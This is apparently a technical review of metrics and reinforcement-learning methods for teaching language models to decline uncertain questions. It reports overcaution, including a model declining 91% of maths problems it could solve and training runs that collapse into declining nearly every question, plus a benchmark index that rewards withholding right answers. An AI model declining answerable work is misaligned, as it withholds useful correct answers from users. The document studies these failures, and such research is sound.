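The area under the curve is the average risk across all levels of coverage. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the order within each group of questions is random. The area doesn't depend on when the model chose to decline, so a model that declined everything would have the same area as one that answered everything if their forced answers and confidence were the same. The area therefore can't be used to detect needless declining.

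The area under the risk-coverage curve also mixes the ability to answer correctly with the ability to identify wrong answers. X gave 27 wrong answers, so its area could not be below 0.042 even if it ranked them all last. Y gave 30, so its area could not be below 0.052. About 0.01 of the gap between the models therefore comes from Y answering slightly fewer questions correctly, and the rest from Y being worse at identifying its wrong answers. The area also gives weight to levels of coverage that nobody would use. For a user who needs at least 95% selective accuracy, the coverage each model can reach at that accuracy is a more useful measure.

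### Precision, recall and the honesty score

Precision and recall measure how well declining picks out wrong answers. Precision is the share of declined tasks that the model would have got wrong, and recall is the share of its wrong answers that it withheld. X has better precision and Y has better recall. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.68 for both models, so it does not show the large difference in how they behave.

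Yang and colleagues use similar measures to compare a model before and after training for honesty. Each version can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline it. The over-conservativeness score, described earlier, uses the questions that the model got right before training. The prudence score uses the questions that the model didn't get right either before or after training, and is the share of these that it declines after training. If the forced answers of X and Y stand in for an earlier version of each model, prudence is the same as recall, 59% for X and 90% for Y.

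Some responses contain both a phrase such as "I'm not familiar with" and the right answer. Yang and colleagues count these as declined in the two scores but as right when measuring accuracy. A model that hedges a lot could therefore look over-conservative even if it withholds nothing from the user.

They combine the two scores into an honesty score:

honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

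This gives 0.77 for X and 0.79 for Y. The average has an answer threshold built into it, which is easy to miss. If the earlier version got *A* questions right and *B* wrong, declining a task adds (1 − *p*)/*B* to prudence on average and *p*/*A* to over-conservativeness. Declining therefore raises the honesty score whenever

*p* < *A*/(*A* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the earlier version's accuracy, so a model that used to get 95% of the questions right gains by declining a task with *p* = 0.9, and one that used to get 20% right gains by answering a task with *p* = 0.3. How much an error would harm the user does not affect this. The two scores are informative side by side, but their average is a poor basis for choosing a model.

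### Comparing declined tasks with the threshold

The answer threshold *t* provides a simple check on whether a model declined too much for a given penalty, which none of these measures shows directly. A task is worth declining only if *p* is below *t*, so the share of declined tasks that the model would have got right should also be below *t*. If it is higher, the model must have declined some tasks it should have answered.

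A model can pass this check and still decline needlessly. Y would have got 23 of its 50 declined questions right, or 46%, which is below the threshold of 0.5 for λ = 1. But of the 30 it was most confident about, it would have got 20 right, and answering those 30 would have raised its score from 44 to 54. The average was lower because it would have got only 3 of the other 20 right. The declined tasks closest to the threshold are the most informative, so an evaluator should group declined tasks by confidence and look at the most confident group first. At λ = 3, where the threshold is 0.75, Y was right to decline all 50.

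Mohamadi and colleagues made a comparison of this kind after training a separate model at each of several penalties. They tested the models on 2,538 hard competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with 16 attempts at each. For each penalised model, they took the problems it declined in at least half of its attempts and measured how a model trained without a penalty did on them. The model trained without a penalty solved 88.5% of problems overall.

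| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold *t* | Problems declined | Share the unpenalised model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 154 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 200 | 41.4% |
| 5 | 0.833 | 321 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 878 | 75.2% |

All four shares are below the threshold. The unpenalised model solved only a third of the problems that the λ = 1 model declined, so the λ = 1 model was clearly picking out hard ones. Answering them would have lost about 0.3 points per problem on average.

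The result for λ = 10 is much weaker evidence. Its threshold is above 88.5%, so a model that declined every problem would also have passed. The λ = 5 result on the medical exam questions in MedMCQA has the same weakness. That model declined 3,958 of the 4,183 questions. The unpenalised model got 47.6% of those right and 50.1% right overall, and both figures are far below the 83.3% threshold.

The problems that a model starts to decline at a higher penalty are more informative. If the 321 MATH problems declined at λ = 5 are all among the 878 declined at λ = 10, the unpenalised model got about 87% of the other 557 right. That is between the two thresholds, 0.833 and 0.909, as it should be for problems worth answering at λ = 5 but not at λ = 10. The step from λ = 2 to λ = 5 gives 77%, which is also between its thresholds. The step from λ = 1 to λ = 2 gives 68%, slightly too high, but is based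 on only 46 problems. The sets may not nest like this, since each model came from its own training run.

Even 87% is an average, so, as with the Maastricht students, it doesn't show whether some of the answers were certain to be correct. If the unpenalised model solved 484 of the 557 problems every time and never solved the other 73, the λ = 10 model gave up 484 certain points. The success rate on each problem over the 16 attempts would show whether this happened.

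Mohamadi and colleagues give success rates for five logic puzzles from another experiment, chosen to illustrate how selective the λ = 10 model had become. The unpenalised model solved three of them in 98% to 100% of attempts, but the λ = 10 model declined them about 70% to 80% of the time. If the λ = 10 model had kept the same ability, it declined these needlessly. In one case it followed the reasoning that had led the unpenalised model to the solution and gave up one step before the end. The λ = 10 model declined the other two puzzles every time. This was correct, but only just, because the unpenalised model solved them in 87.5% and 85.9% of attempts, which is below 0.909. Because the five puzzles were chosen as examples, they can't show how common either case is.

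### AbstentionBench

Some evaluations include questions that have no answer, so the evaluator can mark in advance which tasks a model should decline. *AbstentionBench*, from a team at Meta, contains more than 35,000 questions drawn from 17 existing datasets and three new ones. The questions that call for declining fall into six groups: no one knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on personal views, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

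The team made the new datasets by copying maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question, so each unanswerable problem has an answerable version. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether a response declines. Declining is defined broadly to include expressing uncertainty or answering only part of the question.

The main result is that recall of declining was 24% lower on average in two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, than in versions without this training. Recall fell even in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Allowing them to reason for longer made them more accurate on reasoning tasks but generally reduced recall further. Model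 size had almost no effect on recall.

The judge matched human labels on 88% of a sample. If its mistakes were random and equally common in both directions, they would shrink a difference in recall to about three quarters of its true size, so they could not have created the drop. But if the judge tended to miss doubts in long responses, its mistakes could exaggerate the drop. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the drop may be a different size in current models.

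Recall is also the wrong measure of excessive caution, because a model that declines everything has a recall of 100%. *AbstentionBench* measures precision for this purpose, but concentrates on recall because precision was generally high. However, declining an answerable question lowers precision whether or not the model would have answered it correctly. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model withheld correct answers still needs a forced-answer run on the answerable questions.

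### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that uses the basic rule with λ = 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. It doesn't state the penalty. A grading model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right figure is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly correct. The main score is

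100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A partly correct answer therefore earns 0, the same as declining.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. This is better read as a result about the other 33 models than as a limitation of the score, which is what Jackson and colleagues call it. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, none of those 33 was more useful on these questions than a model that declined them all.

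Scores are now much higher, although the test has changed. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public and added new ones, so scores on the current v1.1 are not comparable with those from 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with a score of 67. The figures for the other models below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Where the firm gives only some of a model's figures, the rest follow from the formulas and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

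| Model | Right | Wrong | "Hallucination rate" | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 4.6% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | 65.3% | 17.3% | 50% | 48 | 13 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2.1% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

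Fable 5.2 scores well above the other models at λ = 1. At λ = 3, its score and those of the two Gemini models are too close to rank them. At λ = 9, Argon scores highest, although it has the least knowledge of the four. A model that had been told the penalty was 9 might have declined more, so the last column shows how these responses would score, not the best score each model could achieve.

The "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is

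incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate's denominator leaves out every question the model got right. Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to about 12% of all questions, which is 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate is 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Neither figure means that more than half of the model's answers are wrong, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

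Withholding a right answer lowers this rate because it adds a declined question to the denominator. Model X in the example above has a rate of 11/31, or 35%. If it also withheld 20 of its right answers, its rate would fall to 11/51, or 22%, even though it would give the same number of wrong answers.

This affects the firm's overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the overall index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. If Fable 5.2 withheld right answers to a further 1% of the questions, it would lose 0.10 index points for accuracy but gain 0.13 for its lower hallucination rate. With these weights, a model gains by withholding right answers whenever its hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions it fails to get right. For Fable 5.2, these figures are 57% and 42%. The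 gain is tiny, but it rewards the model for being less useful. The main AA-Omniscience score doesn't have this problem, because every right answer withheld lowers it by the same amount.

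## Training with separate rewards for right, wrong and declined answers

Developers can teach a model to decline sensibly by showing it examples or by rewarding its own attempts. Researchers tried examples first, but someone then has to decide in advance which questions the model should decline, while the model's abilities are still changing.

### Relabelling the questions a model fails

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) gave a model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference answer. In their main method, the training text always contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A model trained this way still answers every question, even when it adds "I am unsure". In a variant, the training text replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong with one of 16 phrases such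 as "It is not known", so the model learns to decline.

After training on factual questions with this variant, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of new questions on the same subjects and got 87% of those right. After ordinary training on the correct answers, the same model answered every question and got 66.5% right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a declined one earns 0 and a wrong one loses 1, both versions score about 33 points per 100 questions. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the version that declines scores 21 and the other scores −34.

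The labels record what the model could do before training. The untrained model got about 12% of the questions that the variant declined right. The ordinarily trained model must have got at least 40% of them right, because it scored 66.5 points overall and at most 44 of those can come from the questions that the variant answered. Some of this gain may come from learning the expected answer format, but the labels are out of date either way. They are also noisy from the start, since a model with *p* = 0.6 on a question fails a single attempt 40% of the time.

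The habit of declining can also spread to tasks the model does well. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to decline factual questions it had failed in all of 256 attempts. Before this training, the model got 83% of the school maths problems in GSM8K right. Afterwards, it declined 91% of them and got 2.4% right.

### One group of eight responses

Group-relative training with a three-way reward needs no labels of this kind. Suppose the error penalty is 1 and the training program samples eight responses to one question, of which three are right, one is wrong and four decline. A grader, often another language model, sorts the responses and gives 1 to each right answer, −1 to the wrong one and 0 to each that declines. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.66. The table compares the resulting advantages with those under a two-way reward, which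 gives −1 to everything except a right answer.

| Response | Number | Three-way reward | Advantage | Two-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 1 | 1.13 | 1 | 1.29 |
| Wrong | 1 | −1 | −1.89 | −1 | −0.77 |
| Declined | 4 | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.77 |

The two-way reward discourages declining as strongly as it discourages wrong answers. Under the three-way reward, declining becomes only slightly less likely in this group. If one answer had been right and three wrong, declining would have had an advantage of +0.38.

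Declining has a reward of 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean is negative. That happens when λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of right ones, or in other words when

right answers / (right answers + wrong answers) < λ/(1 + λ)

The left-hand side estimates *p* from the group, and the right-hand side is the answer threshold. For each group, this is therefore the comparison a rational agent would make, given the model's current ability. A single group often moves the model in the wrong direction, but training averages over many groups.

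Wei and colleagues added fixed labels to this reward. On questions that the model had failed 256 times before training, declining earned 1 point and any answer, even a right one, lost 1. At λ = 1, the average score on four test sets fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points per 100 questions. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model changed. That is plausible, since the model loses points for right answers it has learned to find. But the drop is small, and they didn't test the explanation by updating the labels.

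### What the reward gains and gives up

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. They compared the two-way reward with three versions of the three-way reward, in which declining earned −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The table gives percentages of the CRAG test questions, and scores per 100 questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
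|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5 | −82 |
| Two-way reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 21 | −58 |
| Declining earns −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 31 | −23 |
| Declining earns 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37 | −2 |
| Declining earns 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 35 | 3 |

The three-way reward with zero for declining led to 20.1 fewer wrong answers and 3.7 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the two-way reward. If the two models would otherwise give the same answers, about 16% of the extra withheld answers would have been right, far below the 50% threshold. Averaged over all four test sets, the drop in right answers was larger, from 52.2% to 44.4%, while wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%. Under the same assumption, about 21% of those extra withheld answers would have been right.

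Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for declining, but they score every model at λ = 1, the penalty that matches a reward of zero. When right and wrong answers earn 1 and −1, a reward of 0.5 for declining sets the threshold at 0.75, the same as λ = 3. At that penalty, the model trained with 0.5 scores slightly higher than the zero-reward model. The model trained with −0.5 scores slightly lower than the zero-reward model even at λ = 1/3, the penalty that matches its own reward.

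The grader matters at least as much as the reward for declining. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with a simple matching rule instead of a language model, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. A matching rule probably marks many right answers as wrong because of their wording, so the model earns less reward for answering than it should.

### A separate model for each penalty

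Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model at each of several values of the penalty λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of group-relative training that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of λ doesn't cancel out in groups with no right answers.

The first tasks were logic puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out which from their statements. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, trained on 80,000 of these puzzles. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the test puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models declined 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

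At λ = 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle. This wasn't the best policy, even with a threshold of 0.952. The model trained at λ = 10 would have earned about 0.56 points per puzzle at a penalty of 20, while declining everything earns 0. A model of this size could therefore have learned to pick out puzzles worth answering, but training at λ = 20 failed to teach it this. The λ = 10 run nearly ended the same way. That model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300.

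The λ = 1 model also declined many puzzles it could solve on another attempt. In a single attempt it got 77.5% right and declined 19.5%. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each declined puzzle until the model answered, up to a total of 64 attempts, it got 92.5% right and declined 0.5%. Of the 19 puzzles per 100 that it no longer declined, about 15 became right answers and 4 became errors. Declining may still have been the right decision the first time, since the model may have been stuck on those attempts and a forced answer might have failed. But a user who is able to ask again has reason to do so before treating a declined puzzle as too hard.

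For the second set of runs, Qwen3.5-4B trained on 3,994 competition problems from MATH. The first three results columns are percentages, and the scores are per 100 problems.

| Training penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at that penalty | Score of the λ = 0 model at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48 | 11.44 | 0.08 | 88 | 88 |
| 1 | 87.61 | 6.25 | 6.13 | 81 | 77 |
| 2 | 85.78 | 6.05 | 8.16 | 74 | 66 |
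| 5 | 81.81 | 5.23 | 12.96 | 56 | 31 |
| 10 | 62.85 | 2.75 | 34.39 | 35 | −26 |

On these problems, every penalized model beat the unpenalized one when both were scored at the penalty it was trained with, and the margin grew with λ. Most of the benefit came from having any penalty at all. The λ = 1 model would have scored 75 at a penalty of 2 and 56 at a penalty of 5, about as well as the models trained for those penalties. Training a separate model was clearly worthwhile only for λ = 10, because the λ = 1 model would have scored 25 at that penalty.

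On medical exam questions from MedMCQA, Qwen3-1.7B got 50% right without a penalty. With λ = 5, it answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. With λ = 10, it declined 99.6%. This was easier to justify than declining every puzzle, because none of the medical models reached a selective accuracy of 90.9%, the threshold at that penalty. The λ = 5 model performed similarly on MedQA, which it had not trained on, answering 5.6% of the questions and getting 86% of those right. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues had only told about the penalty never declined on MedQA.

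Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train one model that adjusts to the penalty stated in the prompt. During training on MATH, each prompt included a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the reward used that penalty. The model declined more when the stated penalty was higher, but its rate of declining varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

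They explain this with a short piece of algebra. The average reward is

share right − λ × share wrong

If the model ignores the stated penalty, the two shares are the same for every λ. Its average reward over all the prompts then equals what it would earn under a fixed penalty of (0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 10)/5 = 3.6. A model can therefore do fairly well by learning one level of caution, and has to learn on its own that using the stated penalty would earn more. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one given the stated penalty. This was a single run of 150 steps, and longer training might change the result. For now, the evidence better supports training several models if a developer wants several levels of caution.

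### Judging a declined response by the rest of its group

TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, adjusts the credit for declining according to *p̂*, their estimate of *p* from the group's answers. In the group of eight above, *p̂* is 0.75, so most of the declined responses probably lost a right answer. With λ = 1, declining avoids a loss of one point if the answer would have been wrong, and gives up a gain of one point if it would have been right. The net benefit is

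(1 − *p̂*) − *p̂* = 1 − 2*p̂*

This is the adjustment, which ranges from +1 when every answer in the group is wrong to −1 when every answer is right. In the example, it is −0.5.

Pan and colleagues argue that the ordinary three-way reward treats all questions as equally difficult. That is misleading, because the advantage of declining already changes sign when half the answers are right. If declining earned 1 − 2*p*, the comparison would be

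answering: 2*p* − 1

declining: 1 − 2*p*

gap: (2*p* − 1) − (1 − 2*p*) = 2(2*p* − 1)

With zero reward for declining, the gap is 2*p* − 1. The adjustment doubles this gap at every value of *p*. The original and doubled gaps are both zero at *p* = 0.5, so the threshold for answering does not change, which is consistent with the formula for contingent credit. Any benefit must therefore come from the adjustment's effect on how training proceeds.

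Pan and colleagues found a problem with using the adjustment as the reward for declining. For example, if a harder question gets one right response, three wrong ones and four that decline, *p̂* is 0.25 and the adjustment is +0.5.

| Response | Advantage with zero for declining | With the adjustment in the reward | With TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.89 | 1.26 | 1.89 |
| Wrong | −1.13 | −1.26 | −1.13 |
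| Declined | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Raising the reward of the four declined responses also raises the group's mean and standard deviation, which reduces the advantage of the one right answer by a third, even though the model most needs to learn from right answers to hard questions. TIAR avoids this by calculating the advantages as usual and then adding 0.5 to those of the declined responses. The drawback is that the advantages no longer average zero within a group.

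Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20 steps on 656 CRAG questions and tested it on the 31 parts of AbstentionBench. Putting the adjustment in the reward lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%. TIAR had a higher F1 for declining than the three-way reward on 17 of the 31 parts, and higher accuracy on 11 of the 24 parts that measure it. If each F1 comparison were a coin toss, TIAR would win at least 17 of 31 about 36% of the time. With Llama, TIAR had the best F1 on one of the six datasets chosen to represent the six categories and tied for best on another, although the abstract reports the best F1 in five of the categories.

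Each result comes from one training run, and runs seem to vary a lot, judging by Pan and colleagues' checks. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, accuracy was 54% without the adjustment, 37% with it at 0.3 of full strength, 56% at half strength and 55% at full strength. They conclude that a weak adjustment destabilizes training. An unlucky run seems at least as likely, since it is hard to see why the adjustment would hurt accuracy at 0.3 but not at half strength. AbstentionBench is also a poor test of this method, because a high F1 there doesn't show that the model withheld fewer right answers.

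### How much depends on the model and the run

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3-4B, on MedMCQA. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer −1, while the credit for declining varied. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + credit)/2. Each table cell gives the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers.

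| Credit for declining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

More credit for declining led both models to decline more, as it should. Granite declined everything at a credit of 0.3, but this was close to sensible for a model that gets fewer than half the questions right. It earned 30 points per 100 questions, and the version trained with zero credit would have earned 32 under the same rule. Qwen's result at zero credit is more worrying, because its score fell from 38 points before training to 29. It made as many errors as before and gave about ten fewer right answers. But the test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a standard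 error of up to 5 points and the drop could be chance.

Training ran into a different difficulty on Hendrycks MATH, the collection of competition problems that Mohamadi and colleagues also used. Granite declined only 0.03% of the problems before training, so about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain a declined one. Training can't reinforce a response that the model almost never produces. After training with a credit of −0.25, Granite declined nothing, although it got 66% of the problems right, up from 46%.

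Jha and colleagues therefore first taught the model to say "I don't know" by example, using it as the label for a random 30% of the training questions. After further training with a credit of −0.5, Granite got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. They point out that this halved the untrained model's errors while lowering accuracy by about ten points. But compared with the model trained on rewards alone, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers and 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems. Relabelling the questions the model had failed, as in R-Tuning, was worse still, leaving it with 21% right and 34% wrong even after training with the same credit.

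Three models were trained on MedMCQA with a threshold of 0.5, which allows a rough comparison between studies. Qwen3-4B declined 16% of the questions, Mohamadi and colleagues' Qwen3-1.7B declined 46%, and Granite declined 78%. Qwen3-4B is a stronger model and had more reason to answer. The other two would each get about half the questions right if they answered everything, so their accuracy doesn't explain why Granite declined so many more. The training settings differed too. A developer can't assume that the same penalty will make different models equally cautious.

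All these experiments used questions with checkable answers and gave the model one chance to reply. Their main result, that a separate reward for declining can remove a large share of a model's errors, is fairly secure. It appeared in several model families, on facts, puzzles and mathematics, and the largest drops in errors are far bigger than the likely variation between runs. Confirming smaller differences, such as those between λ = 1 and λ = 2 on MATH or between TIAR and the three-way reward, would require repeated training runs, which neither Mohamadi and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues report. More test questions would make the estimate for one trained model more precise but wouldn't show how much results vary between runs. Mohamadi and colleagues used the same MATH problems to choose which training step to report and to measure its results, which makes every model look slightly better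 than it is.

Only Wei and colleagues tested a large model. On CRAG, their training raised the score at λ = 1 from 5 to 37 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 32 to 41 for Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model made fewer errors before training, so it had fewer to replace with "I don't know". Results from small models may therefore overstate how much the same reward would help the most capable ones.

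## Why such training can end with a model that declines almost everything

When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles at λ = 20, it ended up declining every puzzle, although some were worth answering. In August 2026, Che and colleagues suggested that this happens because training changes a model in small steps, and the steps that would bring it back to answering become vanishingly small when it declines nearly everything.

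### Two forces that fade together

Let *a* be the probability that the model answers a task at all, whether or not the answer is right. An internal number *v* determines it, with *a* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)), so a large negative *v* means that the model almost always declines. Answering is worth *m* = (1 + λ)*p* − λ points on average, which makes the average reward on the task *a* × *m*. Training moves *v* in proportion to the effect on that reward:

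push from the reward = *a*(1 − *a*) × *m*

The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model also acts on *v*. If it has weight β and the original model had the value *v*₀, it moves *v* by

pull towards the original model = *a*(1 − *a*) × β(*v*₀ − *v*)

The factor *a*(1 − *a*) appears in both. The table shows its effect on an easy task with *p* = 0.95, when λ is 3, β is 0.01 and the original model answered 99% of the time.

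| Chance of answering *a* | *a*(1 − *a*) | Push from the reward | Pull towards the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.0061 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0079 | 0.00091 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.000014 |

As the model answers less often, the reward does less to push it back toward answering, because it rarely earns points for answers. The penalty for drifting from the original model also pushes less toward answering, because it is averaged over the model's current responses, and almost none of those are answers. The penalty can therefore fail to prevent extreme changes, though developers often expect it to prevent them.

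Even the full drift penalty for declining everything is small. If the original model answers 88% of tasks, the penalty is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per task when β is 0.01. On the 100 tasks described at the start, declining everything instead of answering 88% of each kind gains about 0.19 points per task. Declining everything therefore scores higher than the original model, even after the penalty, for any β below about 0.09. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the usual range. A bonus for varied behavior, another common safeguard, fades in the same way. A drift penalty averaged over the original model's responses would not fade, but standard training doesn't use one.

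### How hard tasks drag down easy ones

Fading forces alone would not make a model decline an easy task. If each task had its own *v*, training would always push the model towards answering the 0.95 tasks, and with a weak drift penalty the model would settle on Chow's rule.

A language model has no separate *v* for each task, because the same parameters produce all its responses. Suppose that part of *v* is common to all 100 tasks and that the model answers them all with the same probability. The total push on the common part is

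*a*(1 − *a*) × (50 × 0.8 − 30 × 0.6 − 20 × 2.2) = −22 × *a*(1 − *a*)

The hard tasks outweigh the easy ones, so the common part of the model's tendency to answer falls, and the model becomes less likely to answer the easy tasks too. The model can also learn to treat easy and hard tasks differently. But in the analysis by Che and colleagues, the internal signal that separates them is limited in size, so it needs a very large weight to offset the fall. That weight grows only with the logarithm of training time, while the common part drops quickly.

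Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse and show that, in the class of models they analyse, removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that the average *p* is below the answer threshold.
- The tasks share parameters, and the signal that separates easy tasks from hard ones is limited in size.
- Declining is an action the model can take during training. The repair they propose removes this condition by having the model always answer and report its confidence, and deciding later which answers to withhold.

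A developer can check the first condition before training. The average *p* on the 100 tasks is 0.695, below the threshold of 0.75, so the condition holds at λ = 3. It would not hold at λ = 2, where the threshold is 0.667.

### Why the reward goes up

Answering all 100 tasks earns an average of −0.22 points per task, and declining them all earns 0. If the model declines more and more tasks, easy and hard alike, its average reward rises from −0.22 towards 0, and the training curve looks like steady progress. The best available policy, answering only the 50 easy tasks, would earn 0.40.

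Under plain reinforcement learning, the remaining loss roughly halves each time the training time doubles. A model that declines almost everything eventually learns which tasks are worth answering and starts answering them again, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the weight it has to build up.

Che and colleagues simulated this with two kinds of task, one with a 0.9 chance of a correct answer and the other with a 0.2 chance. With λ = 4.5 and a strong signal of each task's kind, the best policy answered 46.9% of tasks, but the trained policy answered none. With λ = 1, the policy did not collapse, because the average chance of a correct answer was 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5.

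### How normalization loses the penalty

Group-relative training adds a separate problem once answers become rare. Suppose one of eight responses answers and the other seven decline. If the answer is right, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 1/8 and a standard deviation of √7/8. The advantage of the answer is

(1 − 1/8) / (√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

If the answer is wrong, the mean is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the advantage is

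(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7

The size of the penalty λ cancels out, so a wrong answer counts exactly as much against answering as a right one counts in favor, whether λ is 1 or 100. In a group of eight responses, the average push toward answering is (2*p* − 1)√7, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. In a group of *G* responses, √(*G* − 1) replaces √7. The push is positive whenever *p* is above 0.5, so the effective penalty is 1 and the threshold for answering moves from λ/(1 + λ) to 0.5.

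On a task with *p* = 0.6 and λ = 3, training now encourages answering when answers are rare and discourages it when they are common. If such a task had its own *v* and there were no drift penalty, these two effects would cancel, on average over all possible groups of eight, at an answer rate of about 28%, while the correct rate is zero. This balance point falls roughly in proportion to 1/*G* as groups get larger, so the group size determines how often the model answers these tasks.

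Che and colleagues checked this by training a four-parameter answering rule on top of a frozen language model. When answers were rare, the push was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation preserves the penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse, which also occurs under plain reinforcement learning.

### The collapse in a language model

For their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model got 15% to 35% of its attempts right on four fifths of the questions and at least 90% right on the rest. The threshold was 0.818, which corresponds to λ = 4.5. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for declining, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. They used a training method that doesn't divide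 by the standard deviation, to rule out normalization as the cause.

They then measured how often the model answered 500 easy questions it had not trained on. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, with 256 attempts per question at each checkpoint, the model still got 94% to 97% right on average. So it was declining questions on which an answer was worth about 0.7 points.

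A control experiment shows that losses on the hard questions made the model less likely to answer the easy ones, through the parameters shared by both kinds of question. The researchers kept the same questions and random numbers but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, leaving their drift penalty in place. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 throughout, in all three pairs of runs. At the end of training, the reward gradient was zero in the collapsed models and 108 in the control. The gradient of the drift penalty on answering was below 0.0000000002 in the collapsed models.

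The larger Qwen2.5-7B already declined about half of the questions it could answer when offered the option. Its probability of answering also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the less-answered half of the questions had an average probability of about 0.3. This recovery occurred in a single run, and the smaller model never recovered in 8,000 steps, so a developer can't count on more training to reverse the collapse.

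The mixture of questions was extreme, since the model would have got only about 46% right overall, even after allowing for right answers that the automatic grader missed, and the threshold was 82%. The experiment shows that a capable model can collapse this way, but not how likely the collapse is when the model's average accuracy is just below the threshold.

### Mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper

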